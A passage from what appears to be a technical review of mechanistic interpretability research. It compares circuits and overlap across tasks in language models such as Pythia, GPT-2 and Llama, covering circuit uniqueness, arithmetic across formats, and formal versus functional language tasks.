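- The researchers also moved the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the transplanted vector at least 94 percent of the time, and changing bands made almost no difference. They report this for the layer where the swap worked best, which was near the end of most models. The vector may already contain the answer by then, so this is weaker evidence about how the model found it.

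The circuits are not fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on the two more common bands, but circuits for the common bands scored only 72 percent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. Size would explain the difference without a separate mechanism, but it also means the smaller circuits leave out edges that help with rare words.

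A slight advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on a circuit's own band also remained in all five models. It disappeared when the researchers set the excluded edges to zero, so they attribute it to the original ablation method. However, the larger models could hardly do the task under zero ablation, so that test was unlikely to detect a two-point difference.

The way researchers run a circuit can hide these structural differences. In many studies, they keep every outgoing connection of a component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this in Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of the common core rose from about 12 percent to about 97 percent, so most of the performance came from connections that ACDC had not selected. Researchers who test whole components could therefore conclude that two tasks share a sufficient circuit even when the selected edges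 alone would fail.

### Checking that the tests can find a difference

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons for subject-verb agreement, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency across the three length-matched frequency bands was 94 to 99 percent. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy on average. Circuits did significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models, Pythia-410M, by 1.9 points. Circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, so this part of the first result doesn't seem to generalize.

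Results like these would mean little if the tests always found that circuits transfer. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, each signaled by its own cue. Under the first rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and answer with the token after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorized in training.

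Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers ablated parts of these models to confirm that the rules used different components. In six of them, removing attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorized table, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers had the opposite effect. The usual procedure then found the difference in all six:

| Conditions compared | IoU, repeated extractions of one condition | IoU, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
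|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by frequency, Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Copying by frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Agreement by frequency, Pythia-410M | 0.63 | 0.69 | 94% |
| Agreement by frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 98% |
| Copying or memorized table, small models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The IoU between conditions is only moderately lower for the two rules (0.21) than for copying in Pythia-1.4B (0.37). Repeated extractions for the same rule gave highly consistent circuits, so the drop to 0.21 is evidence that the circuits for the two rules differ. In Pythia-1.4B, even circuits extracted for the same condition overlapped little, so the 0.37 does not by itself show a difference between conditions.

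However, the two-rule task was an easy test, since one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. It doesn't show that the procedure could tell apart two mechanisms that use the same components in slightly different ways. The circuits also combine all prompt positions and don't separate the features inside a component, so the procedure could have missed differences at those levels.

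### Counting every possible circuit

ACDC and EAP-IG examine only a tiny fraction of a model's subgraphs, so the variation between their circuits could in principle come from incomplete search. But in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in some very small networks and found that more than one was correct.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" includes a simple example in which small networks were trained on XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Every subgraph connecting the inputs to the output was tested by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether it still gave the right answers. In one network, 85 different circuits did so perfectly. Faithfulness alone therefore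 cannot single out a circuit, because all 85 are equally faithful.

The 85 circuits are not all independent ways to compute XOR, because a working circuit with a harmless extra edge counts as another circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

Even one circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a hidden neuron might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one input is 1, and 1.0 when both are. If activations above 0.2 count as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if the cutoff is 0.7, it computes AND. Both labels are valid if the neurons after it can be labelled consistently. Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit across the 85 circuits.

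The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000, even though the count included only the sparser circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, probably because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models are vastly larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

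Méloux and colleagues also extended the argument to a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and is too large to search exhaustively. They split the network in two and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final part. Any valid circuit in the first part can continue through any of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209. This network is still an image classifier with a single output, and they acknowledge that language models may behave differently.

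They also question whether a unique explanation is necessary. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any circuit that works, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more when asking whether circuits and functional networks coincide, because the answer depends on where a computation takes place, and equally faithful circuits can be in different places.

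### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found an extreme case in a real language model, GPT-2. They searched for a subgraph that could do indirect object identification (IOI) with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both preferred the correct name on every test example. They shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

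As the researchers collected 20 such subgraphs, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a subgraph with only three edges, and they could exclude any one of those edges and still find another subgraph that worked well. They conclude that no edge is indispensable and that a discovered circuit is one of many valid circuits. They think this differs from the backup heads in GPT-2 small because the alternative circuits coexist during normal operation.

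The paper's figures leave some doubt about that last claim. Removing the first subgraph and keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to 46 percent, about what guessing between the two names would give. Yet the rest of the model contained 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the second subgraph works only when most of the model is switched off. In the second case, the search would have found a subgraph that can do IOI but that the intact model may not use for it.

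This makes the result different from the one in the Pythia models, where circuits varied around a common set of edges. Here the search was designed to avoid overlap, so the 4.1 percent is evidence of how far apart two sufficient subgraphs can be, not of how much two ordinary extractions would differ. It still refutes the assumption that sufficient circuits for the same task must overlap.

### What overlap can support

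Overlap remains useful if researchers combine it with repeated extraction and transfer, using the same unit and method throughout:

| IoU between two tasks | IoU between repeated extractions | Transfer between tasks | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Works both ways | The tasks can use the same units, which may or may not be specialized |
| Low | High | Fails both ways | The tasks probably use different mechanisms |
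| Low | Low | Works both ways | The circuits are largely interchangeable, and their differences are weak evidence of different mechanisms |
| Low | Low | Fails | The circuits may be incomplete or unstable, so the question stays open |

A claim of specialization also requires a comparison with unrelated tasks. If the circuits for agreement and plural endings overlap heavily, but each overlaps just as much with the circuit for addition, the overlap is no evidence of machinery specialized for language. If the shared units are specialized for language, removing them should also harm performance on the two language tasks much more than on addition. The component circuits in Li and Subramani's study mostly fail this test. Many of the neuron circuits pass it, but they vary too much between prompts to describe the whole task.

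Transfer in only one direction usually suggests that one circuit contains more of what both tasks need. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, a circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, but the two-operand circuit handled only two-operand problems. The two sets of problems may share a mechanism that the three-operand circuit extends, a relationship that the labels "same" and "different" would both miss.

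*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* gives another reason why a task may have no single circuit. Averaging scores over all prompts can mix several mechanisms, so the study groups the prompts first and finds a circuit for each group. In some cases, two groups had circuits that each failed on the other group's prompts. The study also cites work on entity binding, the ability to keep track of which properties belong to which object. Earlier research had described a single circuit for this ability, but later researchers found three interacting mechanisms instead.

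"The circuit" for a task may be a family of subgraphs, for at least two reasons. Different prompts may require different mechanisms, or several subgraphs may each be sufficient to produce the right answer to the same prompt. Extracting the circuit repeatedly helps describe this family by showing which edges recur and which are replaceable. But edges may recur because the extraction method is biased toward them, and edges that vary may carry the part of the computation that differs between prompts.

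Suppose a model has two faithful circuits for grammatical agreement, one wholly inside its language network and the other mostly outside it. Two researchers who each found a different one would reach opposite conclusions about whether circuits and networks coincide. Both would be right about the circuit they found, but neither would have shown where the model normally works out agreement.

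## Do closely related tasks share a circuit?

A functional network serves a whole ability, so a network made of circuits would need units shared by many of the tasks that use that ability. Shared units should be easiest to find in closely related tasks. If a model solved "2 + 5" and "two plus five" with unrelated circuits, its arithmetic network would be only a list of circuits, one for each way of writing a sum. Related tasks must therefore share units for circuits and networks to coincide, but this isn't enough, because two tasks can share units for reasons that have little to do with the ability, such as having the same kind of answer.

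### Names and colours

Early circuit studies each described one task, which left open the possibility that a model has a separate mechanism for each task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested this by comparing indirect object identification (IOI) with a task called Colored Objects. In IOI, the model has to name the person who receives something. In Colored Objects, it reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and has to give the colour of the pencil. The wording and grammar are quite different, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

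The researchers used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects. They found each circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's effect on a particular later component. They started with the heads that most affected the answer and worked backwards to the heads that most affected those. This gave the heads three kinds of role:

- Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that a word has appeared before. In IOI this is the giver's name, and in Colored Objects it is "pencil".
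- Inhibition heads, in IOI, use that signal to turn later heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, content gatherer heads do the opposite job and direct later heads towards the right colour.
- Mover heads attend to the candidate words and copy the one they attend to most into the output.

The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about 2. The seven unshared heads are the three content gatherers, the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to.

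GPT-2 medium always answered Colored Objects with one of the three colours on the table, but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help rule out the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 percent.

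The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to use the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The change in the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as their role in IOI would predict. So the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names, even though the model doesn't normally use it well for colours.

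Merullo and colleagues also checked two less similar tasks. The Greater-Than circuit shared 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit and 4 with the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of its 16 components with both. These figures exaggerate the contrast with the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, because that comparison left out MLP blocks, which make up half or more of the components in the Greater-Than and capitals circuits. Counting only heads, Greater-Than shares 3 or 4 of its 9 and the capitals task shares 4 of its 7. Colored Objects still shares clearly more with IOI, at 25 of its 28 heads.

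The overlap may disappear in larger models. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. IOI and Colored Objects shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on Colored Objects, though they were not among the most important heads for that task. Ten heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so the cutoff may explain some of the drop. If the rest of the drop is real, related tasks in a large model may rely on the same kind of head in different places, which a network defined by location would not show.

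### Ten ways to edit a string

Merullo's team had to work out afterwards which steps their two tasks shared, but Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, chose tasks whose relations they knew in advance. They trained a small transformer (58 million parameters) to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. Six of the operations take one string: copy it, echo its last symbol, repeat the whole string, reverse it, swap its first and last symbols, or shift the first symbol to the end. The other four take two strings and either join them, in either order, or remove either one.

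The circuits consist of neurons, here meaning single dimensions of the output vectors of attention and MLP modules. For each operation, the researchers trained a mask to keep as few neurons as possible while still matching the full model's output, with every other neuron fixed at its average for that operation. The circuits kept between 13 percent of the neurons, for copy, and 39 percent, for prepend, which puts the second string first. The table gives some of the results:

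| Circuits A and B | IoU | Accuracy of A on B's task | Accuracy of B on A's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append and prepend | 0.46 | 0% | 64% |
| Reverse and swap | 0.42 | 1% | 27% |
| Copy and echo | 0.39 | 0% | 83% |
| Reverse and shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Copy and repeat | 0.27 | 0% | 90% |

The IoU expected by chance is about 0.22 for append and prepend and less than 0.1 for the other pairs, so related operations do share neurons. But, as in GPT-2 small, moderate overlap doesn't reliably predict whether one circuit can do the other's task. Copy and repeat have the lowest overlap in the table and the best transfer. Transfer between them runs in one direction, from repeat to copy, which makes sense if repeating a string involves copying it.

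A circuit can seem to transfer to another task better than it does when the two tasks have similar outputs. Mondorf and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, where 1 is a perfect match. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task because most symbols in a swapped string stay where they were. It scored 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

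The circuit also depended on the ablation method. When the researchers set the excluded neurons to zero instead of to their averages, the resulting copy circuit had an IoU of 0.19 with the first one, half the overlap between the copy and echo circuits. Different random seeds led to the same circuit.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by taking every neuron in either one. The repeat circuit gets 6 percent of echo problems right and the reverse circuit gets none, but their union gets 78 percent. The union of swap and reverse gets 33 percent on shift, compared with 7 and 0 percent for the separate circuits. Circuits for related operations therefore seem to contain parts that can help perform an operation neither circuit was extracted for.

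A network assembled from circuits could, however, fail at tasks that its member circuits can do. The union of repeat and reverse contains the entire reverse circuit, yet its accuracy on reverse is 10 percent, down from 96. One likely reason is that the researchers held the neurons outside the union at their averages for repeat, not reverse. The neurons added from repeat may also interfere.

### Versions of one task

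Circuits also transfer unevenly in language models, even between versions of a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of versions in three models. The tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. One pair might be IOI with two people and with three, for example, or IOI with active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

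Edge overlap was similar whether transfer worked in both directions (a median IoU of 0.54) or only one (0.55), and somewhat lower where it failed in both (0.45). All three figures are far above the 0.03 expected by chance for circuits of this size. Near-identical tasks therefore have overlapping circuits, but a circuit for one task can still work poorly on another. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

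Pooling the versions into one circuit would hide these differences. The same study extracted a single circuit from a mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts, although the separate circuits for these tasks fail on each other's task. The combined circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Only 28 percent of its edges belonged to both of the separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of two different mechanisms. A single faithful circuit for sums in digits and sums in words would therefore not be evidence that the model solves them in the same way. Researchers have to find a circuit for each format and then compare them.

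### Sums in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, made this comparison in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. People who can solve "44 + 22" can also solve "forty-four plus twenty-two", but the models often couldn't. The researchers asked whether a model succeeds on the worded version when it uses the same units as for digits.

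Their "circuit" is a list of high-scoring hidden MLP neurons, not a tested subgraph. To score the neurons, they paired each problem x with a version x′ that swaps plus and minus, and recorded the model's own answer to each. M measures how strongly the model's output favors its answer to x over its answer to x′, rescaled to equal 1 on x and 0 on x′. As in EAP, a neuron's score is a difference in activation multiplied by a gradient. The difference is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt on x minus its activation at the end of the prompt on x′, and the gradient is M's gradient at x′.

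The numeric circuit is the 1 percent of neurons with the highest average score on problems in digits. Circuit loading measures how much a particular problem engages that circuit:

loading of a problem = the sum of its scores over all neurons in the numeric circuit

In an invented example, the numeric circuit has three neurons, which have scores of 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05 on "forty-four plus twenty-two". This gives a loading of 0.25, which means that giving these neurons their values from x while the model reads x′ would restore an estimated quarter of the preference for the answer to x. The scores are based on the model's own answers because scores based on the correct answers could describe neurons that would produce the right answer in a format where the model hardly ever gives it.

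| Format | Median accuracy | Mean IoU with numeric circuit | Correlation of IoU with accuracy across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

An IoU of 0.145 means that the English and numeric lists share about a quarter of their neurons. The IoU expected by chance is about 0.005. The model almost always failed worded problems that barely engaged the numeric circuit, but it could still fail problems that engaged the circuit strongly, for other reasons.

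To check that the result didn't depend on the gradient estimate, the researchers directly replaced the activations of the numeric circuit's neurons. This restored more of the preference on problems that the models solved, and the relation was much weaker for random neurons. In Llama-3.1 8B, loading explained 11.0 percent of the variance in correctness for English problems, about the same as the model's uncertainty over its next token (11.9 percent). Uncertainty explained more than loading in Spanish (20.4 percent compared with 5.3) and Italian (11.1 compared with 6.0).

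Difficulty might explain part of the correlation. The model could engage the circuit more on easier problems and also answer more of them correctly. Half of the problems have three numbers instead of two, and half require a carry, but the comparison of predictors didn't include either property. The Italian list comes mostly from wrong answers, so its low overlap may reflect a failure to do arithmetic in Italian rather than a separate circuit for Italian arithmetic.

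A further test supports the second explanation for the low overlap, that the model's wrong answers reduce it. In Llama-3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues drew samples with 80 percent correct answers in every format and found a new circuit for each format. Loading on any format's circuit then predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. Loading on a numeric circuit found only from wrong answers predicted almost nothing. So the formats seem to share the most circuitry when the model is solving the problem.

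### Sums in symbols, code and stories

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They tested three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using only problems that the model solved. Their "heuristic neurons" are hidden MLP neurons that respond to simple numerical patterns, such as results within a certain range or with a certain remainder. Earlier work had suggested that language models do arithmetic by combining many such neurons instead of following one procedure.

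In Llama-3 8B, the researchers searched the neurons in layer 16 and above at the last token of the prompt. They estimated each neuron's effect with gradients, then measured the effects of the best candidates by activation patching. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and divided the number in the top k of all three lists by the number in the top k of at least one.

This overlap peaked when the lists included about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they grew. Random lists would overlap more as they grew, so the three formats seem to share a small core of important neurons, with more format-specific ones ranked lower. Noise may also contribute to the decline, because the rankings come from 100 prompts per format and operation, and neurons with small effects would be harder to rank consistently even within one format.

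Replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages quickly impaired arithmetic in all three formats, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division required larger sets. This second test left every attention head and all the earlier layers intact, so it shows that the shared neurons are sufficient among late MLP neurons, not that they form a circuit running from the problem to the answer.

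The same limit applies to the most striking result. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying them for random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

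That conclusion is too broad, because the copied activations may already contain the answer. In all three formats, a simple classifier could read the answer from the last token's vector from layer 19 onwards, and the copied activations include those layers. The model could have failed originally at a much earlier step, while extracting the numbers from a story or a line of code. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attention heads that carry the numbers in symbolic sums were not enough for word problems or code. The model may therefore process the formats separately at first and use the same components later.

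### Why related tasks share units

Kisako and colleagues tested whether tasks share circuits because they share vocabulary, by varying words and calculation separately in five models. One task asks for the answer to "2 * 1 + 3", and another asks for the answer to "two times one plus three". A third asks only for the symbolic expression to be written in words, and a fourth asks for the reverse conversion. The circuits for calculating in symbols and in words were similar, but the circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out differed. Shared vocabulary therefore can't explain most of the circuit sharing in arithmetic.

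Two tasks may also share attention heads because their answers have the same format, and this explanation is harder to rule out. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on symbolic problems also affect answers to the same kind of problem in ordinary language. But both versions end in "yes" or "no", so the heads could be combining evidence or just producing a yes-or-no answer.

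Li and Subramani's results suggest that a shared answer format can make component circuits look alike without requiring many of the same neurons. Under relevance patching, their multiple-choice questions about colours and about science shared many components (IoU of 0.46 to 0.86), although the subjects have little in common. For hidden MLP neurons, the overlap between the colour and science questions was at most 0.19, well below the overlap between the easy and hard science questions, which share both a format and a subject.

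It could still explain much of the core that Naganna and colleagues found, since every problem in their study ends in a number written as one token. For symbolic addition in Llama-3 8B, nearly four fifths of the labels they gave to the shared neurons concern the result, not the numbers being added. A neuron that favours results with a certain last digit might help to calculate 66, or it might help to write "66" whatever the task. In Kisako's study, converting words to symbols also starts with writing a number but involves no calculation, and its circuit differed from those for arithmetic. This is evidence that the arithmetic circuit as a whole does more than help to write numbers, but this late group of neurons could still do only that.

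The remaining alternative to a common computation is that related tasks share general-purpose parts. This clearly explains some sharing, as with the mover heads that copy names and colours and also help to name capitals. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found a similar mixture of specific and general parts in its search for the heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches with different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but they repeatedly found a general component that worked across relations.

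The two arithmetic studies are less prone to this problem than studies of whole components, where specificity is often low, because they give a score of zero to neurons that respond equally to both versions of a problem. But neither study compared its shared neurons with those for a task outside arithmetic. There is fairly good evidence that worded and symbolic sums share a computation, but less evidence that the shared neurons are used only for arithmetic.

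Even a shared head can contribute something different to each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between which facts a head responds to and how its output affects later components, either of which may change with the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1 8B whose output relates to cities when the task is to name a country's capital, whether the prompt uses instructions or examples. When the task is to name the company behind a product, the same head's output relates to companies. Grouping components by operation would place this head in a single fact-retrieval network, while grouping them by subject would divide its work between geography and business.

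## Circuits for the form and the use of language

Sums in digits and sums in words are two versions of one task, but a functional network has to serve tasks that look quite different. The brain's language network, for example, responds to both grammar and word meaning. If a language model has a similar network, its circuit for choosing "are" over "is" should overlap heavily with its circuit for identifying roses as flowers, because both tasks belong to formal competence. Both should overlap little with the circuits for functional tasks, such as naming the capital of France. Hanna and colleagues tested this prediction in five models, and their results support only part of it.

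### Eleven circuits in five models

The researchers picked five formal and five functional tasks to cover most of the abilities in Mahowald's scheme. They left out the rules for how words can sound, which a text-only model can't show, and social reasoning, because models are generally poor at it. They also ran one functional task in reverse, from capital to country, which makes eleven circuits per model.

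The models were Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Qwen-2 7B and Gemma-2 2B, all without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. For each task, the researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The sizes in the table are averages over the five models:

| Task | Kind | Example and expected answer | Share of the model's edges |
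|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" | 0.71% |
| Gendered pronouns | Formal | "Maria said that": "she" | 0.40% |
| Negative polarity | Formal | "The customer that the managers liked has": "never", not "ever" | 2.24% |
| Hypernymy | Formal | "Roses are a type of": "flower" | 4.75% |
| Wug test | Formal | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two": "trults" | 2.08% |
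| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Functional | Naming the person who receives something | 3.24% |
| Entity tracking | Functional | Naming the object in Box F after a list of boxes | 4.54% |
| Colored Objects | Functional | Naming the colour of one object on a table | 3.00% |
| Greater-Than | Functional | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18": "43" or more | 1.05% |
| Country to capital | Functional | "France, whose capital,": "Paris" | 0.99% |
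| Capital to country | Functional | The same facts in reverse | 1.78% |

In the negative polarity task, "ever" is correct only if the sentence begins with a word such as "no". The wug test uses invented nouns, so a model can't have memorized their plurals.

The models did well on most of the tasks, and the exceptions were mainly functional tasks. On IOI, they gave the right name 55 to 79 percent of the time, and OLMo scored only 42 percent on entity tracking.

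### Little overlap anywhere

The median IoU was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional circuits, and 0.11 between a formal circuit and a functional one. Formal and functional circuits therefore share few edges, as predicted. But formal circuits share only slightly more with each other, although they were predicted to share many.

An IoU of 0.15 is larger than it looks. Hanna and colleagues built dummy circuits from random edge scores, drawn so that a few edges scored far higher than the rest, as in real circuits. Most of these had an IoU below 0.02 with the real circuits. Even nearly identical tasks had IoUs far below 1. The two capital tasks had an IoU of 0.43, and three versions of Greater-Than in Llama-3 8B had IoUs between 0.25 and 0.31.

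Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap figure for formal tasks. The pronoun circuit has 0.40 percent of the edges and the hypernymy circuit has 4.75 percent, so their overlap could reach only about 0.08 even if the pronoun circuit lay wholly inside the hypernymy circuit. Based on the average sizes in the table, the median maximum possible overlap is about 0.33 for formal pairs, 0.46 for mixed pairs and 0.55 for functional pairs. The formal pairs therefore come closer to their maximum than the other pairs, and the median overlaps understate how much the formal circuits have in common.

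The tasks fell into groups, but not the predicted ones. Hanna and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the tasks whose lists of IoUs are most alike. Agreement, negative polarity and the wug test formed one group, which then joined with Greater-Than, a mathematical task. A second group, with an average IoU of 0.27, contained IOI, entity tracking and Colored Objects, and it joined with hypernymy.

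Hypernymy may have the wrong label, since some researchers see little difference between knowing what "rose" means and knowing a fact about roses. Relabeling it as functional would make one of the groups more consistent, but it wouldn't explain why Greater-Than was grouped with the grammatical tasks.

### Whether English prompts cause the overlap

The model receives all the functional tasks as English text, so its circuit for naming capitals might include components that process sentences. That circuit would then overlap with circuits for grammar even if the model stored its knowledge of geography elsewhere.

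The functional circuits did not consistently contain the formal ones. The pronoun and agreement circuits, the two smallest, lay largely within most other circuits. But the functional circuits included a smaller share of the edges in the negative polarity and hypernymy circuits, and the hypernymy circuit included a larger share of many functional circuits' edges than they did of its edges. Circuit size explains most of these differences. It also weakens the point about ceilings, because the small formal circuits fit inside large functional circuits too.

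Hanna and colleagues then rewrote the functional tasks for Llama-3 8B without sentences. Greater-Than became "1842 < 18", for example, and Colored Objects became a list of coloured objects followed by the name of one of them. The overlap with formal circuits remained low but didn't disappear. But a list like this still contains ordinary words, and a model may well process it much as it processes a sentence.

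Two extra tasks contain no English sentences, so they better test whether reading sentences explains the overlap between formal and functional circuits. Math consists of sums such as "25 + 3 =", and in Echo, the model must repeat the last of four random tokens. Their circuits had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits, close to the 0.11 for functional tasks in English, so reading sentences can't account for most of the overlap. The Math circuit's overlap with the Greater-Than circuit wasn't especially high, although both tasks involve numbers.

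### The MLP connections in every circuit

Every circuit includes all the MLP blocks. Of the edges that appear in all the circuits, 69 percent connect one MLP block to another, and about 96 percent have an MLP block at one or both ends, even though attention heads far outnumber MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part of the circuits an "MLP backbone".

The shared edges start and end at every depth of the model, so they don't form an early stage that assembles word pieces into words before separate formal and functional networks take over.

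The backbone's function is unclear. Researchers have described MLP blocks as assembling words, storing facts and performing steps particular to one task. The backbone may also do different things in different circuits. An MLP block contains thousands of hidden neurons, so two tasks could use the same edge between two blocks while depending on different neurons at each end. Li and Subramani's results make this quite likely, since the hidden neurons they found were much more specific to a task than the components were.

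The backbone can't explain all the overlap either, because the median IoU fell only slightly without it and the same pairs of tasks still overlapped most. Some of the remaining overlap may come from units that carry several unrelated signals, which Hanna and colleagues did not try to rule out. They argue that a model with separate networks should still show no consistent overlap, because the brain's language network shows none even though brain localizers don't guard against such units either.

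### Running one circuit on another's task

Median cross-task faithfulness, by contrast, was higher within each kind of task than between the two kinds. It was 0.11 when a formal circuit ran on another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit ran on another functional task. Between the two kinds, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

The clustering also changed. For each task, Hanna and colleagues listed how well every circuit performed it, then grouped the tasks with the most similar lists. The five formal tasks formed a cluster of their own, and the two capital tasks formed a pair separate from the other functional tasks. Five tasks chosen at random from the eleven would have a 1 in 462 chance of being exactly the formal ones, so the formal cluster is unlikely to be luck.

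The formal cluster also appeared at a faithfulness threshold of 0.90, and in circuits made of whole components or of neurons (here, dimensions of a component's output vector). The divide between formal and functional tasks was clearer in the component and neuron circuits than in the edge circuits. Among component circuits, those for agreement and negative polarity did fairly well on each other's tasks and on pronouns and the wug test. Overlap remained low in both component and neuron circuits and still didn't separate formal tasks from functional ones.

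Low overlap is good evidence against a single formal network like the brain's, in which all formal tasks would depend on much the same units. The faithfulness results suggest a looser arrangement, since circuits with few edges in common can still share the most important ones. Hanna and colleagues describe a collection of formal mechanisms, of which each task uses only some. The localizer results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues fit this, since different kinds of agreement shared units but most grammatical phenomena did not. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar from a lesion study. The study isolated circuits for particular language functions, such as grammatical fluency, but the types of aphasia it produced in the model were highly entangled.

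The evidence for a divide between formal and functional mechanisms is weaker than the neat clusters suggest. A median of 0.11 means that in half of the formal pairs, one task's circuit recovered 11 percent or less of the other task's performance. Most formal circuits can't usefully perform another formal task, though they do even worse on functional tasks.

The clustering groups tasks by their whole lists of scores, so two tasks can end up together partly because the same circuits fail on both. Tasks grouped together in the diagram therefore don't necessarily have circuits that can replace each other.

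The clusters may also partly reflect something simpler than formal competence, namely the operation the model performs. In IOI, entity tracking and Colored Objects, the model has to copy the answer from the prompt. In the tasks for agreement, pronouns and negative polarity, it chooses between short, common words that don't appear in the prompt. Copying can't explain the whole divide, because Greater-Than and the capital tasks don't involve it. But the capital tasks are two directions of one task, which leaves very few functional tasks for telling the explanations apart. Repeating the analysis with components and neurons doesn't help, because it uses the same tasks.

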